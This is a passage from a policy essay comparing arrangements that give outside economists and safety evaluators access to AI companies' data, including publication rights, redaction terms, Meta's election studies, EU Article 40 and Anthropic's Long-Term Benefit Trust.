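In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes the aim as "credible, independent evidence". Researchers control the design and analysis, but must share their findings with OpenAI's economists during the research and coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review covers accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context".

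Context is a much looser standard than accuracy. If a study found that firms with ChatGPT hired fewer junior bookkeepers, OpenAI might ask for a paragraph on the firms' higher productivity. That request could be fair, but it could also lead to months of negotiation over emphasis. In its call for proposals, OpenAI names no one outside the company who would settle a dispute. Individual contracts may be clearer, since OpenAI describes the published terms as preliminary.

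OpenAI doesn't appear to have chosen its first group of researchers for their optimism. Its list of 14 projects includes one by Anders Humlum of the University of Chicago, whose earlier work with Emilie Vestergaard in Denmark found that chatbots had almost no effect on pay or working hours. Falling out with OpenAI would also do less harm to well-known academics with permanent posts than to a doctoral student whose thesis depends on the company's data.

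OpenAI also has three economists in residence: Annie Liang of Northwestern University, Avinash Collis of Carnegie Mellon and Prasanna Tambe of the Wharton School. They lead their own work and bring outside expertise, but what they write about OpenAI's data while on the team is best treated as in-house research.

Separately, OpenAI is giving $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in API credits to organisations developing new policies, and invites them to challenge its assumptions. More than 400 people and organisations responded to the call. Most received nothing, so the many who hope for a later round have a small incentive to soften any criticism of OpenAI. Anthropic's grants create the same incentive.

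### What outsiders can do with released data

Researchers can use a released dataset without ever having had contact with the company. Anthropic publishes data with its Economic Index and has released the exact results that its three pilot partners received, and OpenAI publishes Signals. Anyone can download these files, combine them with other records and publish without asking permission, as the Stanford economists did when they combined the Index with payroll data.

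Outsiders can use the published data to redo the arithmetic, try different weights and test whether a result depends on one occupation or one week, but they can't redo the classification. If Claude has labelled "make it firmer" as automation, the file counts one more automated conversation, and nobody outside the company can read the message and disagree. Outsiders also can't study anything the company didn't measure, so they can't use a file of task counts to find out whether users were under 25.

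Even totals can reveal more than a company intends. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so a reader can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this harmful by itself.

Releasing full text is riskier. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 interviews with professionals who had agreed to take part. A few weeks later, the computer scientist Tianshi Li reported using ordinary AI tools to link 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published papers. So a company can have honest reasons for refusing to release conversations. Letting an approved researcher read a sample in a secure room would be a reasonable compromise for checking classifiers.

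### The publishing rights of safety evaluators

Safety evaluators, who test whether models could do something dangerous, have recently won clearer rights than most economists have. As late as June 2026, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

In September, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with talks about outside evaluations who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full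 text of reports.

The resulting agreements differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, records and employees | A few models, selected tests and past results |
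| What the company can remove | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about it | Can dispute a redaction publicly | Can explain how it affects the conclusions | Can say if it significantly affected the conclusions |

METR, an outside evaluator, has the most independence. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic gives newcomers less independence. It plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its approval to publish.

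Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can ask for redactions of "non-public information", which could cover most of a report because almost everything an evaluator learns inside OpenAI is non-public. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it can report which access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

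Under an unusual restriction, Apollo Research can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

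OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* places the rules for this under "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for giving a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. That is a good reason to delay a report on a weakness in a monitoring system, but not a study of hiring, because unemployment figures wouldn't help anyone attack the company.

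Critics noted that these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' staff and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Transluce and Apollo have confirmed much of this.

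Payment varies too. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, and METR takes none from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. METR does accept free access and computing credits from them, and lists Google DeepMind among the companies it has worked with. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture also sells businesses help with adopting AI, which gives it a second reason to want AI companies to do well.

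These rights don't help anyone check the economic research directly. Even the METR staff inside Anthropic can't see customer data, so they can't test whether the Economic Index classifies conversations correctly. But economists could ask for some of the same terms. Publishing a list of the data a company refused to give a researcher would take almost no effort and reveal no user's secrets.

### What happened when Meta let researchers in

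Social media companies faced the same problem earlier. For a set of studies of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with 17 outside academics led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. Meta covered the costs of the research but didn't pay the academics. They registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers, while Meta's staff ran the analyses on the raw data.

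Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He wrote in the journal Science in 2023 that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that it had achieved only "independence by permission" and shouldn't be a model for future collaborations. The academics often had to learn from Meta's staff what data the company had and how its systems worked, so they could miss a good question because nobody had told them that the data existed.

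A later dispute supports his concern. In one experiment, the academics replaced Facebook's usual feed with a chronological one and found that users saw more content from untrustworthy sources. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed in Science that Meta had used emergency measures against misinformation during part of the experiment. The usual feed therefore contained less untrustworthy content than normal, so the comparison may have made Meta's algorithm look better than it was. Meta had announced such measures at the time, and they made the result hard to interpret without anyone having to falsify anything.

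An AI company could cause the same confusion by changing its chatbot halfway through a study. If OpenAI made ChatGPT less flattering in May, an outside study of emotional dependence from April to June would mix data from two versions of the chatbot. Researchers need a dated list of such changes, including small ones that the company never announces.

Outsiders have also caught errors in data Meta supplied. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found that a dataset Facebook had given researchers didn't match a report the company had published. The dataset left out about half of US users. He could find the mistake only because the two sources covered the same activity. Few overlapping sources exist for Claude or ChatGPT, though comparing a company's statistics with independent surveys could reveal large errors.

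Anthropic's pilot has the weakness that Wagner described. The company chose the partners and ran the tool, and it will decide whether to repeat the pilot. Stanford, Oxford and METR may have been completely free to publish, but the company's choice of partners could still influence other researchers who hope to be invited next.

### Legal rights to data

A law can require companies to give researchers access to data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act does this for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many technology companies have their European headquarters there. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them, protect the data and make their results freely available. The rules for access to non-public data took effect in October 2025.

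If a company objects that the data would expose trade secrets, it can propose an alternative, but the regulator decides. This is the most important difference from the voluntary programmes, where the company usually judges its own confidentiality claims.

The law applies to a chatbot only if the European Commission designates the chatbot, or a service it belongs to, as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold, and the Commission began considering whether to designate it. Even if it does, lawyers could argue over whether the duty covers all of ChatGPT or only conversations that involve a web search, which would exclude the baker's letter.

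Google Search has been on the Commission's list since 2023. Researchers therefore have a better legal claim to data on AI Mode, which is part of Search, than to data on the separate Gemini app. Claude is not attached to a search engine or social network that would bring it under the law in the same way.

Economists face another obstacle, because Article 40 is for research on "systemic risks". The law's list of these risks includes harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and mental wellbeing, but not to jobs or wages. Research on whether chatbots make lonely people dependent would fit easily, but a team studying job losses among junior bookkeepers would have to argue that losing work threatens a fundamental right.

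Outside researchers can get chat histories from users, and AI companies can't stop them. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which they can give to a researcher. The researcher can read every message in the shared chats and ask the user what happened afterwards, such as whether a landlord lowered the rent. People who volunteer their conversations are unlikely to be typical, and they will probably leave out the most embarrassing ones.

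### Comparing the arrangements

The table below scores each arrangement from 0, where the company has full control, to 3, where outsiders do. For checking, 0 means outsiders can check almost nothing, and 3 means they could repeat the whole study. A question mark means the score depends on the project or contract.

| Arrangement | Question | Data | Money | Publication | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
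| In-house study of usage data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's economists in residence | 2 | 0 | 0 | ? | 0 |
| OpenAI's Exchange | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic's Economic Futures grants | 1 | ? | 1 | ? | ? |
| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| METR's safety work at Anthropic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Transluce's safety work at OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Released datasets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
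| Meta's 2020 election studies | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access under Article 40 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Conversations donated by users | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The scores are judgements, and another reader might change several by a point. The score for money is 2 where the company pays for data or computing but not the researchers' salaries. Meta gets a 2 for checking because approved researchers can apply to use an archive of the project's data.

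Adding up the rows would be misleading. Donated conversations come out best, but a few thousand volunteers can't show what hundreds of millions of people do. Released datasets come out ahead of Anthropic's pilot overall, but only the pilot let outsiders ask a new question about Claude conversations. A researcher would do best to combine these sources, for example by using donated conversations to test a classifier and a company's full records to count how often something happens.

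Google DeepMind is not in the table because no comparable programme for outside economists is known there. Of the companies discussed, its parent, Alphabet, has the clearest legal duty to open its data.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A body with authority over the company could help by reading material that the public can't see. Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described in 2023 as a group of people with no financial stake in the company who would gradually gain the power to choose most of its board. Anthropic says the Trust helped develop the Anthropic Institute's research agenda, and the Trust is meant to use the institute's findings.

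This would put the Trust in an unusually good position to review the institute's research. Suppose the institute finishes 20 studies and Anthropic publishes 15. Trustees would know no more than the public unless they could see all 20. With that access, they could ask about the unpublished five and, if the answers were bad, eventually change the board.

The agenda doesn't specify which of these it would be. It gives the trustees no stated right to see unpublished drafts or the changes reviewers requested, or to speak privately with a researcher. The power to choose directors is also poorly suited to getting a delayed paper on junior hiring published.

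OpenAI has made a more specific promise about safety. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take complaints about access directly to the committee. Anthropic could give its trustees the same right over economic and social research, and let them state each year how many finished studies the company has not released.
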